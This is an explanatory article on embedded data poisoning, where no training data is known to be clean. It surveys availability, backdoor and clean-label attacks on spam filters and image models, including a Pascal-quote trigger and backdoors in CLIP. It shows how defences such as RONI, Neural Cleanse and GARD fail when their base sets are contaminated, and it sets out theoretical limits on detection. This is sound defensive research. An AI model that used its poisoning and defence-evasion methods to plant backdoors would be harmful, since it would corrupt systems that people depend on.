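# Embedded data poisoning: defending a learner when no part of its training data is known to be clean

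## What the embedded poisoning scenario is

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the machine-learning system trained on them misbehaves. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known attack, in 2006, misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In the embedded poisoning scenario, any poison is already somewhere in the data when training begins, and the person training the system has no evidence that any part of the data is clean.

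Suppose a company wants to train a spam filter on ten years of its own archived mail, filed as either spam or legitimate mail ("ham"). Anything from a blacklisted address went automatically into the spam folder. Years ago, a spammer who knew this could have deliberately sent messages from such an address and filled them with the vocabulary of ordinary business letters. Securing the archive today would not remove those messages. Cryptography can protect a data set on its way from a trusted source, as *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) points out, but nobody can be sure that the set was not attacked before it left.

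The archive is the filter's training set, and each message's verdict, spam or ham, is its label. Developers usually hold back two more sets of data. They use the validation set to choose settings that the learning algorithm does not choose itself, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They use the test set to estimate how well the finished model will do on messages it has never seen. All three sets commonly come from the same archive, so an attacker who tampered with the archive may have tampered with all of them.

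### Three kinds of attack

An availability attack tries to make the model too inaccurate to use. The ham-like spam in the company's archive would be one, and the arithmetic of a simple filter explains why it works. A naive Bayes filter gives each message a score for each class *c* (spam or ham),

$$\log \alpha_c + \sum_i x_i \log P(w_i \mid c),$$

where α is the prior probability of the class, x the number of times a word occurs in the message, and P the frequency of that word in the training messages of the class. The higher score wins. Suppose, with invented figures, that "meeting" makes up 0.1% of the words in ham and 0.01% of the words in spam, so that each occurrence multiplies the odds in favour of ham by ten. If the attacker doubles the amount of text in the spam folder with ham-like messages, the word's frequency there rises to 0.055%, and the factor of ten shrinks to less than two.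 The same happens to every other ordinary word, and honest mail starts to look like spam.

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) tested this scenario in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, using a public corpus with 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages for training. The accuracy of a standard naive Bayes filter dropped rapidly once the number of attack messages passed 20,000, which is more than the 15,977 unpoisoned training messages. A variant of the attack that used only words more common in ham than in spam reduced accuracy faster.

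A backdoor attack makes a model behave as the attacker wants when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and normally otherwise. In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) used a Pascal quotation, of the kind people put in email signatures, as the trigger. They appended it to a tenth of the training spam and relabelled those messages as ham. The resulting filter sorted ordinary mail with 97.9% accuracy, slightly better than a filter trained on clean data, and let through 99.4% of the spam that carried the quotation. The clean filter let through about a quarter of such spam, so the quotation got some spam through even without poisoning. Their attacker also trained the model, which someone who can only tamper with an archive could not do, but the poisoned messages would look the same in either case.

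"Clean-label" describes the attacker's method rather than the aim, so both targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks can be clean-label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the inputs, but their labels still look correct. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) gives the standard recipe for images. The attacker takes a correctly labelled picture, say of a dog, and alters its pixels slightly until a network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of one particular picture of something else. A network trained on the altered dog picture then tends to classify that other picture as a dog too. NIST classifies such an attack as "targeted poisoning" because it uses no trigger and leaves accuracy on everything else unchanged.

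Usage varies a little. NIST's definition depends on whether the attacker controls the labels, so even the ham-like spam would qualify, because the company's own blacklist labelled it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, adds that the change should be imperceptible and preserve the meaning of the sample. This narrower definition is more useful to a defender because it excludes poison that a person could notice by looking, such as a business letter in the spam folder, and keeps cases like the altered dog, which still looks like a dog.

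### The definition, and the easier case beside it

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), a review of attacks on classifiers and defences against them, defines the embedded scenario by two conditions. The learner cannot assume that the initial training set was clean, and it has "no available means (time stamps, data provenance, etc.)" for identifying a subset guaranteed to be free of poison. Provenance is the record of where a sample came from, who handled it and when. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis had already used the word "embedded" in the spam-filter paper of November 2018, for an attack whose messages are an unknown subset of the original training data.

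The review contrasts the embedded scenario with a clean-start scenario, common in other work, in which the training set is clean at first and poison gets in later through further data collection, online learning (where a model keeps updating as new data arrive) or a malicious insider. The clean-start scenario is easier because the learner has clean data to start from and, often, a particular batch to suspect. It can train with and without that batch and see whether including it lowers accuracy on clean validation data. In the embedded scenario, the learner can't rely on this comparison because no part of its training data is known to be clean.

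The listed routes, such as "insider" and "online learning", are ways for poison to reach the training data, not part of the definition. Either of these two can lead to either scenario, depending on what the learner knows about the start and whether anyone can locate the change. One archive of 50,000 messages can illustrate all the combinations.

| What the learner knows about the archive | What the learner can vouch for | Scenario |
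|---|---|---|
| It was clean in 2020, and every later addition carries a reliable date | Everything up to 2020 | Clean-start |
| It was clean in 2020, but an insider has since edited some messages, leaving no date and no backup | No identifiable part | Embedded in effect |
| Nobody knows whether it was ever clean, but reliable records give each message's origin, handlers and date | Whatever the records tie to a source the learner has reason to trust | Not embedded, if any such part exists |
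| Nobody knows whether it was ever clean, and there are no records | Nothing | Embedded |

The undated insider edit fits the definition only loosely, because the set began clean and the 2019 review lists insiders among the clean-start cases. But a clean start only helps a learner that still has access to the clean data. With a backup from 2020, the company could compare the two versions message by message and find every edit. Without one, knowing that the archive began clean doesn't help the company tell which of the 50,000 messages to trust, so it makes sense to treat the case as embedded.

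Reliable records establish where a message came from and when, but not whether the sender was honest. A date is useful only if the defender also knows when the attacker could first have got in, and an origin only if the defender has grounds for trusting it. An archive with perfect records is still an embedded case if all its messages came from strangers. In online learning, a filter that updates every night on fresh mail still has an embedded problem if it started from an archive nobody can vouch for.

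A learner can know nothing about the attack and still be outside the embedded scenario if some of its data has been verified. In *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a recent defence for image classifiers, the defender doesn't know how many samples are poisoned, which ones, or by what method. But it has a small set of training images that a forensic expert has verified one by one, some as clean and some as poisoned, and the embedded scenario rules out such a set. Most defences compare the training data with a similar base set, a small set of samples presumed clean, and *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) observes that most existing defences simply assume the defender has one. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), for example, gives its defender 250 guaranteed clean examples, and the defences that Han and colleagues list require between 100 and 10,000.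 A learner whose base set is drawn from the suspect archive and merely presumed clean is still in the embedded scenario.

### What each side knows

*BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, by Li, Miller and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of the defender's position. The defender has the training set as the attacker left it and no other samples known to be clean. The defender does not know whether an attack has taken place or, if one has, which samples are poisoned, which classes they are in or how many there are, and the number may differ from class to class. In the mail archive, the poison might be in the spam, in the ham, in both or in neither. Ordinary labelling mistakes make poisoned samples harder to identify, because they may look much like deliberate ones. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* reports that such mistakes can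 affect as much as 30% of a data set.

Cinà and colleagues describe a defender by which of four things they have: access to the training data, a separate clean validation set, control of the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. Someone who trains a filter on an old archive has all of these except the clean validation set.

Papers differ more in what they assume about the attacker, and their results depend heavily on those assumptions. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the subject well enough to produce realistic samples of every class, can insert them into any class, and is unaware of any defence in use. Many attacks need little more than that. The 2019 review by Miller and colleagues notes that an attacker planting a simple backdoor may need no knowledge of the classifier, only some legitimate examples to carry the trigger, a way of getting them into the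 training set with the target label, and perhaps a rough idea of the set's size. A white-box attacker, at the other extreme, knows the training data, the model and its settings. An adaptive attack goes further and takes account of the defence it has to get past.

Sources disagree about how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. The 2019 review considers it plausible that an attacker knows the classifier in full but less plausible that the attacker also knows the detector deployed alongside it. NIST studies white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case. Someone who planted poison in an old archive in 2018 could not have tuned it to a detector published in 2025. But the defender does not know that the poison is that old, and poison made to look as ordinary as possible may get past detectors that did not exist when it was written.

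### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set, but a reported figure may be a share of only one class. The 10% in the Pascal experiment is a share of the spam, which made up about a fifth of the usable messages, so roughly 2% of all usable messages were poisoned. The success of an availability attack is the drop in accuracy on clean test data. A backdoor is supposed to leave that accuracy unchanged, so evaluating one requires both the clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* computes this rate by adding the trigger to every test example except those already in the attacker's target class, which would count as successes even if the trigger had no effect.

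A detector that flags suspicious samples has a true positive rate, the share of poisoned samples it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of clean samples it flags by mistake. Neither rate is very informative on its own. If 100 of 10,000 messages are poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 90 poisoned messages and 495 clean ones. Fewer than one in six of the messages it removes are poisoned, and the ten poisoned messages it misses may still be enough for the attack to succeed.

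All of these figures come from experiments in which the researchers planted the poison themselves. The owner of a real archive cannot calculate a true positive rate without knowing which samples are poisoned, or an attack success rate without knowing the trigger. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that a given prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training samples were poisoned. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents such guarantees as a response to the limits of defences built against particular attacks. A certificate does not require anyone to find the poison, but the stated number is still an assumption, because nobody knows how many samples in the archive are poisoned.

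### What the defender can do

The company cannot check suspect data against clean data because it has no data known to be clean, so it has to settle how much anyone could guarantee without it. It can then turn to its provenance records. Even incomplete records may narrow down which part of the archive is suspect or what an insider could have done. Where the records are insufficient, the company can try sanitization, which means removing suspected samples before the final training. One way is to model how the samples of each class are distributed and remove those that seem to belong elsewhere. Another is to train a network on all the data and look for traces of a backdoor in its internal features. A more modest aim is to find a subset clean enough to serve as the base set for another defence.

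The company can also leave the poison in the data and train in a way that limits its influence. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, judge that most training-time defences, including sanitization, remain largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors, so neither removing the poison nor limiting its influence is a safe default. If the filter keeps learning from new mail, the company has to choose between them again with each update. Developers who train large models on web text face the same choice with far more data than anyone could read. In each case, they then have to test the result, quite possibly on data from the same doubtful source.

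## Why checks that need clean data fail

### Testing a message by its effect

An obvious way to look for poison in the company's archive is to check whether training on a message makes the filter worse. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues turned this idea into a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They had attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter, with messages that each contained tens of thousands of ordinary English words, an extreme form of ham-like spam. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of ham.

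RONI tests one message at a time. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the suspect message, and counts how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong. The defender averages this count over five such draws and rejects the message if it did significant harm. In a small preliminary experiment, each attack message reduced the number of correctly sorted ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

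RONI failed against a "focused" attack, in which the spam contains words expected in one future email, such as a competitor's bid. The harm appears only when that email arrives, so testing on the validation messages may not reveal it. RONI would probably miss the backdoor with the Pascal quotation for the same reason, since the backdoored filter sorted ordinary mail slightly better than a clean one. Even with clean data, an impact test only finds harm that shows up on the validation set.

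Miller and colleagues point out that RONI assumes clean initial training data and clean validation data, and the company has neither. If it draws its 70 messages from an archive that is 1% poisoned, about half of all draws will contain at least one poisoned message, and the chance that all five draws are clean is about 3%. Poison among the 20 training messages hides the effect of the suspect message, because a second attack message adds little to the harm done by the first. Poison among the 50 validation messages can reverse the test's result, because a filter that has learned the attack will match those messages' labels.

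The company might instead train on the whole archive and see what happens when it takes one message out. The way SpamBayes scores words shows why this doesn't work. Before some smoothing, the spam score of a word *w* is

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H},$$

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain the word. Suppose, with invented figures, that a word occurs in 10 of 5,000 ham messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.09. A hundred attack messages containing the word raise the score to 0.908, and taking one of them out lowers it only to 0.907. The company would have to remove about ninety of them together to bring the score below 0.5.

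So it has to test groups of messages, and there are too many groups. Even if the archive held only 1,000 messages and the company knew that exactly 30 were poisoned, the number of candidate groups would be

$$\binom{1000}{30} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{57}.$$

At a billion retrainings per second, trying them all would take about 8 × 10⁴⁰ years. The company also doesn't know how many samples are poisoned, so the candidates are all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹. Miller and colleagues conclude that this "combinatoric explosion" makes RONI impractical for embedded attacks. Records of where the data came from could narrow the list to a few groups worth testing, and a clever search would not need to try every group. But any search would still need a trusted validation set to judge which removals had helped.

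### Poison in the base set

Many other defences avoid this search by comparing the suspect data, or a model trained on it, with a small base set. In *META-SIFT*, the revised version of *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how five defences perform when a few poisoned samples slip into the base set. They tested four against BadNets, a standard backdoor attack that stamps a small pattern on training images and changes their labels to the target class. They tested the fifth, MW-Net, on a training set in which 20% of the labels were wrong.

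| Defence and its job | Base set | Measure | No defence, or guessing | Clean base set | Contaminated base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: flags poisoned images | 100 photographs (CIFAR-10) | Share of poisoned images caught | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% (1 poisoned) |
| MNTD: flags backdoored networks | 1,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) | AUC | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% (10 poisoned) |
| Neural Cleanse: removes backdoors | 1,000 traffic signs (GTSRB) | Attack success rate (lower is better) | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% (30 poisoned) |
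| I-BAU: removes backdoors | 1,000 traffic signs (GTSRB) | Attack success rate (lower is better) | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% (8 poisoned) |
| MW-Net: trains despite wrong labels | 100 photographs (CIFAR-10) | Test accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% (20 mislabelled) |

The frequency detector learns to distinguish clean images from images the defender has deliberately altered by their frequency patterns. A single triggered image included among the clean ones probably causes it to treat the trigger's pattern as normal. That would explain why it missed almost all the poison, when flagging images at random would have caught half.

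MNTD trains many networks, some on the unchanged base set and some with planted triggers, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the base set is contaminated, the supposedly clean networks may also have backdoors, in which case the classifier learns from mislabeled examples. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it rates a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one.

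Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both paste a reconstructed trigger onto some base-set images and retrain the network to give those images their true labels, so it unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class. A poisoned image in the base set has the real trigger and the attacker's label, so retraining on it strengthens the link again. I-BAU fails with less contamination than Neural Cleanse, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to I-BAU pasting the trigger onto fewer images.

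MW-Net weights the training samples so that the resulting model does well on the base set, so wrong labels in that set distort the weights. Here the base set had 20 wrong labels in 100, the same rate as the training data, so it was no cleaner than a random sample of that data. MW-Net still beat ordinary training by 12 percentage points, which makes its result less alarming than the others.

A random draw would have been worse for the two backdoor removers. The attacker had poisoned 5% of their training data, so 1,000 random samples would include about 50 poisoned ones, compared with 8 and 30 in the experiment. The company can't count on drawing a clean base set at random either. If 500 of its 50,000 messages are poisoned, a random base set of 100 has a 37% chance of being clean, and one of 1,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance.

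Zeng and colleagues tested each defence at only one level of contamination, so their table doesn't show how quickly protection fades. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this for a newer defence that repairs backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. GARD distorts each of 20,000 clean images in two ways, once across the whole image and once in a small patch, to change the model's internal representation as much as possible. It then retrains the model to represent the distorted images like the originals. When the base set was clean, this reduced the success rate of an attack called BadCLIP to 0.82%. Adding one poisoned image to the 20,000 raised the rate to 19.03%, two to 68.68%, and twenty to 98.80%.

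Two images had such a large effect because both carried the target class's label. The base set had only 20 images of each class, so the poison made up one in eleven of the images with that label. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so a defender watching it would have had no warning. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues left all images of the target class out of a clean base set, and GARD worked even better, with an attack success rate of 0.03%. A defender who knew the target class could therefore remove this kind of poison by leaving that class out of the base set, but an embedded defender doesn't know the target class.

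Wang and colleagues find the size of the base set somewhat reassuring, because 20,000 images are easier to verify than the 500,000 that several rival methods use. But the verification would have to be almost perfect, and Zeng and colleagues found that neither human inspectors nor existing automated tools were precise enough for the defences they tested.

There is some evidence, though, that a base set doesn't always have to come from a trusted source, provided the defender has another reliable way of choosing it. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) tested defences that normally need clean data, giving them samples split off from the poisoned training set as probably clean. The defences succeeded in 23 cases with 5% of the training data, guaranteed clean, in 25 with a tenth of the poisoned set to split, and in 35 with all of it. The comparison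 favours the poisoned set, which was two to twenty times larger than the clean one. The split also depends on CLIP, which was itself trained on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet.

### Settings chosen on clean data

A defence that doesn't use a base set can still need clean data to choose its settings. Li and colleagues tested a defence that gives each training sample the most common label among its K nearest neighbours, the samples most similar to it. Their training set had 10,000 correctly labelled images of five MNIST digits and, in the strongest attack, 4,000 more with random wrong labels. A linear support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, reached 57.1% accuracy when trained on this mixture, compared with 96.2% without the attack. Relabelling raised accuracy to 95.4% with K = 10, but only to 84.6% with K = 3. The defence's inventors had suggested K = 10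 after tuning on a clean validation set.

A rough calculation explains the gap. Suppose an image's neighbours all show the same digit as the image. On average, 71% of them have the right label, and the wrong labels are spread over the other four digits. With three neighbours, there is a 20% chance that fewer than two have the right label, in which case the vote is tied or lost. With ten neighbours, the right label gets an average of about seven votes and each wrong label gets less than one.

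Li and colleagues argue that the choice of K becomes crucial without clean validation data, though in this example poisoned data might have been good enough. If the validation labels had been wrong at the same rate and just as randomly, the K = 10 classifier would have scored about 68.5% on them and the K = 3 classifier about 61.5%, so the company would still have picked K = 10. Poison that pushes in one direction is more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a fifth of the validation mail is attack mail labelled as spam. A setting that classifies 95% of honest mail correctly but disagrees with all the attack labels scores 76%. A setting that classifies only 80% of honest mail correctly but has learned the attack, and so matches all the attack labels, scores 84%. The company would choose the second setting.

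Copying a setting from the literature is also unsafe. When Li and colleagues used K = 10 on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 photographs, the defence wrongly flagged 46% of the images and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 71.5%. Much of the problem came from the features that the method used to measure similarity. With features from a separately trained encoder, accuracy was 83.2% without poison and 86.5% under the strongest attack. But the company would also have to choose the features without clean data for comparing the alternatives.

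Another defence in the same study removes a fixed share of the training data. Li and colleagues set that share to the true poisoning rate to show the method at its best, but the owner of a real archive doesn't know that rate. Li and colleagues' own defence chooses its settings by a statistical criterion and reached 94.4% in the MNIST test, slightly below the result for the well-tuned K = 10.

Nelson and colleagues had already tried choosing settings from poisoned data. By default, SpamBayes files a message as ham if its score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Their attack raised the scores of both ham and spam, so they trained the filter on half of the poisoned training set and used its scores on the other half to pick new thresholds. With these thresholds, the filter no longer filed any ham as spam, but it filed almost all spam as "unsure", even when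 attack messages made up only 1% of the training set.

### Clean references in a recent detector

New defences still assume clean data. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detects poisoned images using labelled clean references, by default 30 per class. It first trains a network on the suspect data. For each training image, it mixes the network's internal features for clean references of the same class to match the image's features as closely as possible, then subtracts the mixture from the image's features. Next, it looks for a class in which many of the remainders point in a common direction, as they might if the images shared a trigger. Within that class, it flags the images whose remainders extend furthest in that direction. Across twelve attacks and three datasets, SCR caught more than 99.5% of poisoned samples on average in each dataset and flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones.

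The clean references are needed twice, to build the mixtures and to set the threshold for flagging an image. The threshold is

$$\tau = \bar{s} + t\,\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{m}},$$

where *s̄* and *σ̂* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the *m* references in the class, and *t* is about 2.46 when *m* is 30. To see what contamination might do, suppose that clean references score 0 and poisoned ones score D, the typical score of a poisoned training image. One poisoned reference among the 30 then puts the threshold at about 0.49D, which is still low enough to catch most of the poison. Three put it at 0.86D and four at about D, where roughly half the poison would escape. This simple calculation leaves out the effect on the mixtures. A poisoned reference could help to reproduce the trigger's features, and subtracting the mixture would then remove the very signal that SCR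 looks for.

In three of the CIFAR-10 tests, poisoned images made up 10% of the target class. If the defender had drawn the 30 references for that class at random from the suspect data, an average of three would have been poisoned, and the chance of drawing no poisoned images would have been about 4%.

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors, six of which also need clean samples. Of the other two, SPECTRE was given the target class and the number of poisoned samples in advance, which a defender facing embedded poisoning would not know. Only FLARE needed neither clean samples nor that information. Its average detection rate ranged from 33% to 53% across datasets, and it caught nearly all the poison in some attacks and almost none in others.

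## What can and cannot be guaranteed without trusted data

FLARE's results are uneven, and a better detector might not be reliable either. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can reliably find poison in general without either clean samples or advance information about the attack, because a trigger may be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data. Any guarantee then has to rest on an assumption about either the clean data or the attack.

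### One data set with two possible histories

Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrate the problem on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They generated images of hats and pasted them onto varying numbers of photographs labelled "cat". Classifiers trained on these photographs were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, yet the altered photographs are fairly realistic and still correctly labelled. A collection could contain just as many cats in hats without any tampering, because people enjoy photographing them.

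The same thing could happen in the company's mail archive. Suppose 500 letters in the ham folder end with the Pascal quotation. In one history, an honest supplier who likes Pascal wrote them all. In the other, a spammer wrote the same 500 harmless letters to teach the filter that the quotation is a sign of honest mail. Without records of origin, the two archives are identical, so a detector whose only input is the archive flags the letters with the same probability *q* in both histories. Its chance of a false alarm is *q* and its chance of missing the attack is 1 − *q*. These always add up to 1, as they would if it flagged the letters by coin toss. A larger network or a faster computer can't change that. The company can do better only with an assumption about natural mail that makes one history more likely, such as that suppliers hardly ever quote Pascal.

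This rules out a detector that works for every natural distribution and every trigger. A defender may still be able to find a particular trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph, because it is reasonable to assume that few natural photographs have one. Khaddaj and colleagues also argue from examples rather than a theorem. They concede that the hats would need more careful editing to fool a person, and real attackers' edits may be no more careful.

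The argument also doesn't prevent the company from limiting the damage. A filter that lets through any spam with a Pascal quotation has a weakness, regardless of who wrote the 500 letters. Khaddaj and colleagues give examples of such weaknesses in untampered data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". A defender could therefore look for features with too much influence and decide whether the model should rely on them, without determining how they got there.

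### Knowing the clean distribution is not enough

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that the problem remains even if the defender knows exactly what natural data look like. Their detector has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean samples, which is far more information than any base set could provide. It has to decide whether an attacker has replaced some of the samples with samples from another distribution. Attack and no attack are equally likely, so a guess is wrong half the time.

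Pichler and colleagues even require the poison to differ greatly from the clean data. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same sample, and set it to at least 1 − β for some small β. A detector with an error probability of at most δ against every such attack then needs a training set of size

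$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\delta}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\delta)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1)\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}},$$

where |𝒳| is the number of different samples that could exist.

Suppose there are a million possible messages, all equally common in clean mail, and an attacker secretly picks a thousand of them and sends only those. Detection is difficult even though the distance between the two distributions is 0.999, because each attack message is just as common in clean mail as any other. Only repeated messages could reveal the attacker, and repeats take time to appear. For an error probability of 10%, the formula requires at least 40 messages.

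Real data sets have far more possible samples. Pichler and colleagues calculate that, with the same β and δ, a detector would need at least a billion records for Adult, a table of census data, and 10³⁶⁹⁷ images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They conclude that a detector must also assume something about the attack.

The theorem is more pessimistic than practice in one respect, because it counts any sufficiently different distribution as an attack, even if training on it does no harm. The attacker with the secret thousand messages, for example, might barely affect the filter. However, Pichler and colleagues construct a harmful example with 150 samples, half of them poisoned. The attacker flips the labels and shifts the inputs so that the one statistic the detector tests stays the same. The poison moves the classifier's decision boundary without triggering the detector, though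 testing a different statistic might have revealed it.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) offers a more hopeful result. It proves that if a poisoned item affects the model, it cannot be exchangeable with clean data, which means roughly that swapping the two would change the statistics. But the resulting test uses clean samples, and it is still unknown how many it needs or whether it could detect some kinds of poison without any.

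### The limit at one half

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, provides another kind of guarantee. The learner tries to get nearly the right answer despite the false samples, rather than trying to find them. The share of real data, α, determines what is possible.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why one half is a natural limit on the fraction of poisoned data. Suppose half of the measurements in a data set cluster around 0 and the other half around 10, with the same spread. One cluster is real and the other is an attacker's copy, shifted by 10. The learner cannot tell from the data whether the real cluster is the one at 0 or the one at 10, so any single estimate of the real average will be off by at least 5 in one of those cases. If the attacker shifts the copy by 1,000 instead, the error can be at least 500.

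Once real data form a clear majority, the attacker can no longer build a copy as large as the real data. Charikar and colleagues show that if 51% of the data are real, a learner can produce a single estimate of the average with an error of at most a constant times σ, where σ bounds the standard deviation of the real data in every direction.

Few attackers could replace half of a large data set, but replacing half of one class may be enough. A learner that estimates each class separately needs most of the examples in each class to be real. In the spam-filter experiment by Miller and colleagues, accuracy began to drop rapidly when only 29% of the spam folder was real.

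### Returning a short list

When less than half of the training data are clean, a learner can still narrow the possibilities through list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns at most *m* answers and succeeds if at least one is within a stated error of the truth. Charikar and colleagues explain that this can work because false data that closely resemble the real data can shift an answer only a little, and the algorithm can separate out false data that differ a lot, since they form their own group.

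For averages, they prove that *n* samples with *d* features each are enough if *n* is at least *d*/α. The algorithm then returns a list whose length is at most a constant times 1/α, and with high probability one of its candidates μ̂ satisfies

$$\|\hat\mu - \mu\| \le C\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}},$$

where μ is the real average and C is a constant that they leave unspecified.

Suppose a company has a spam folder with 30,000 messages, of which 10,000 are real spam, so that α = 1/3. The company describes each message by 5,000 word frequencies and wants the average frequencies in real spam. The theorem requires 15,000 messages, and the company has twice that many. An attacker wrote the other 20,000 messages in two groups of 10,000, each as varied as real spam but centred on a different vocabulary. The company finds three equally large clusters, A, B and C. The average of the whole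 folder lies between their centres and may be far from all of them, but a list of the three centres contains a good estimate of the average for real spam. The attacker gains little by making more clusters, because a cluster much smaller than 10,000 can't be the real one and the folder can hold only three of that size.

A more exact version of the bound allows the company to trade the length of the list for accuracy. The list has at most

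$$m \le \left\lfloor \frac{1}{(1-\eta)\alpha} \right\rfloor$$

candidates, where the company can choose any η up to 1/2, and the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√η. With α = 1/3, η = 0.2 gives at most three candidates. Raising η to 0.5 allows six and reduces the error bound by 37%.

The company has to supply a value for α, which an embedded defender doesn't know. If it assumes that a third of the folder is real when only a quarter is, the algorithm may discard the true cluster for being too small. Assuming a tenth is safer, but the list grows to ten or more candidates, and the square root in the error bound rises from 2.3 to 5.5.

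Classifiers trained directly on labelled examples are harder to protect than averages. For such classifiers, Charikar and colleagues bound how far the average loss, a measure of the classifier's errors, can exceed the best achievable. In their example of linear classification, the bound is a constant times 1/√α, or about 1.7 times that constant when α = 1/3. A classifier that ignores its input has a loss of only 0.69, so they call the bound essentially vacuous. Even a tight bound of this kind would not rule out a backdoor, because it covers only the average loss on real data, where the trigger hardly ever occurs.

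### Choosing from the list

The company needs information from outside the folder to choose between the candidates. In semi-verified learning, the learner has a large untrusted data set, of which a share α is real, and *k* verified samples from the same distribution as the real data. Charikar and colleagues expect that *k* proportional to log *m* is enough to choose between *m* candidates.

If the centres of A and B in the example were 10σ apart, one verified spam message would almost always be enough to tell which of the two was real. If they were only 2σ apart, a single message would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint about 16% of the time (assuming a normal distribution), but the average of nine messages would do so about 0.1% of the time.

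This guarantee applies to an easier scenario than the embedded one, but it suggests that a few verified messages could help a great deal, if the company can find them. Picking messages at random is not a substitute. Suppose a method needs five verified messages and the company draws five at random from the folder. All five are real in about one draw out of 243. After about 730 draws, the company can be 95% sure that at least one set was entirely real, but it doesn't know which, so it again has a list of candidates, now 730 long.

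Even the best candidate on a short list can be some way from the truth. If the length of the list is only polynomial in 1/α, an error of about √ln(1/α) standard deviations is unavoidable. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can overcome this limit. They assume that the real data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For any error ε, a list of

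$$L = \exp\left(O\left(\frac{\ln^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

candidates then contains one within ε of the truth, however many features the data have. They also prove that no algorithm can manage with a list of a lower order of size.

If the hidden constants are 1 and α stays at 1/3, an error of 0.5 takes about 125 candidates, and an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁵². The number of trusted samples needed to choose between them grows only as ln L/ε², which gives about 20 for an error of 0.5. Averaging trusted samples alone, with 5,000 features, would take about 20,000 for the same error. But Chen and colleagues' efficient algorithm also needs more than exp(L) untrusted samples, or about 10⁵⁴ here. The algorithm scales polynomially with the number of features, but for now the result only establishes what is possible in principle and doesn't give the company a usable method.

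Knowing which samples came from the same source can lower the limit of one half. In *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017), many people each label *r* randomly chosen items. A share α of them are honest and mislabel each item with probability *p*, while the others may all work for the attacker. With the true labels of a fixed number of random items, the learner can recover almost all the labels if

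$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

If honest people make no mistakes, they must make up more than 1/2 of the labelers when each person labels one item, more than 1/4 when each labels two, and more than 1/1,024 when each labels ten.

The case of two labels shows why. A pair of messages can be labeled as spam and ham in four ways. If more than a quarter of the people are honest, the correct combination gets more than a quarter of the votes, so at least one wrong combination gets less than a quarter and the learner can eliminate it. Doing this for every pair leaves only a few substantially different ways to label the whole archive, and the learner can use the verified labels to choose among them. If a quarter or fewer are honest, the dishonest people can make all four combinations equally common, and the votes may then contain no information.

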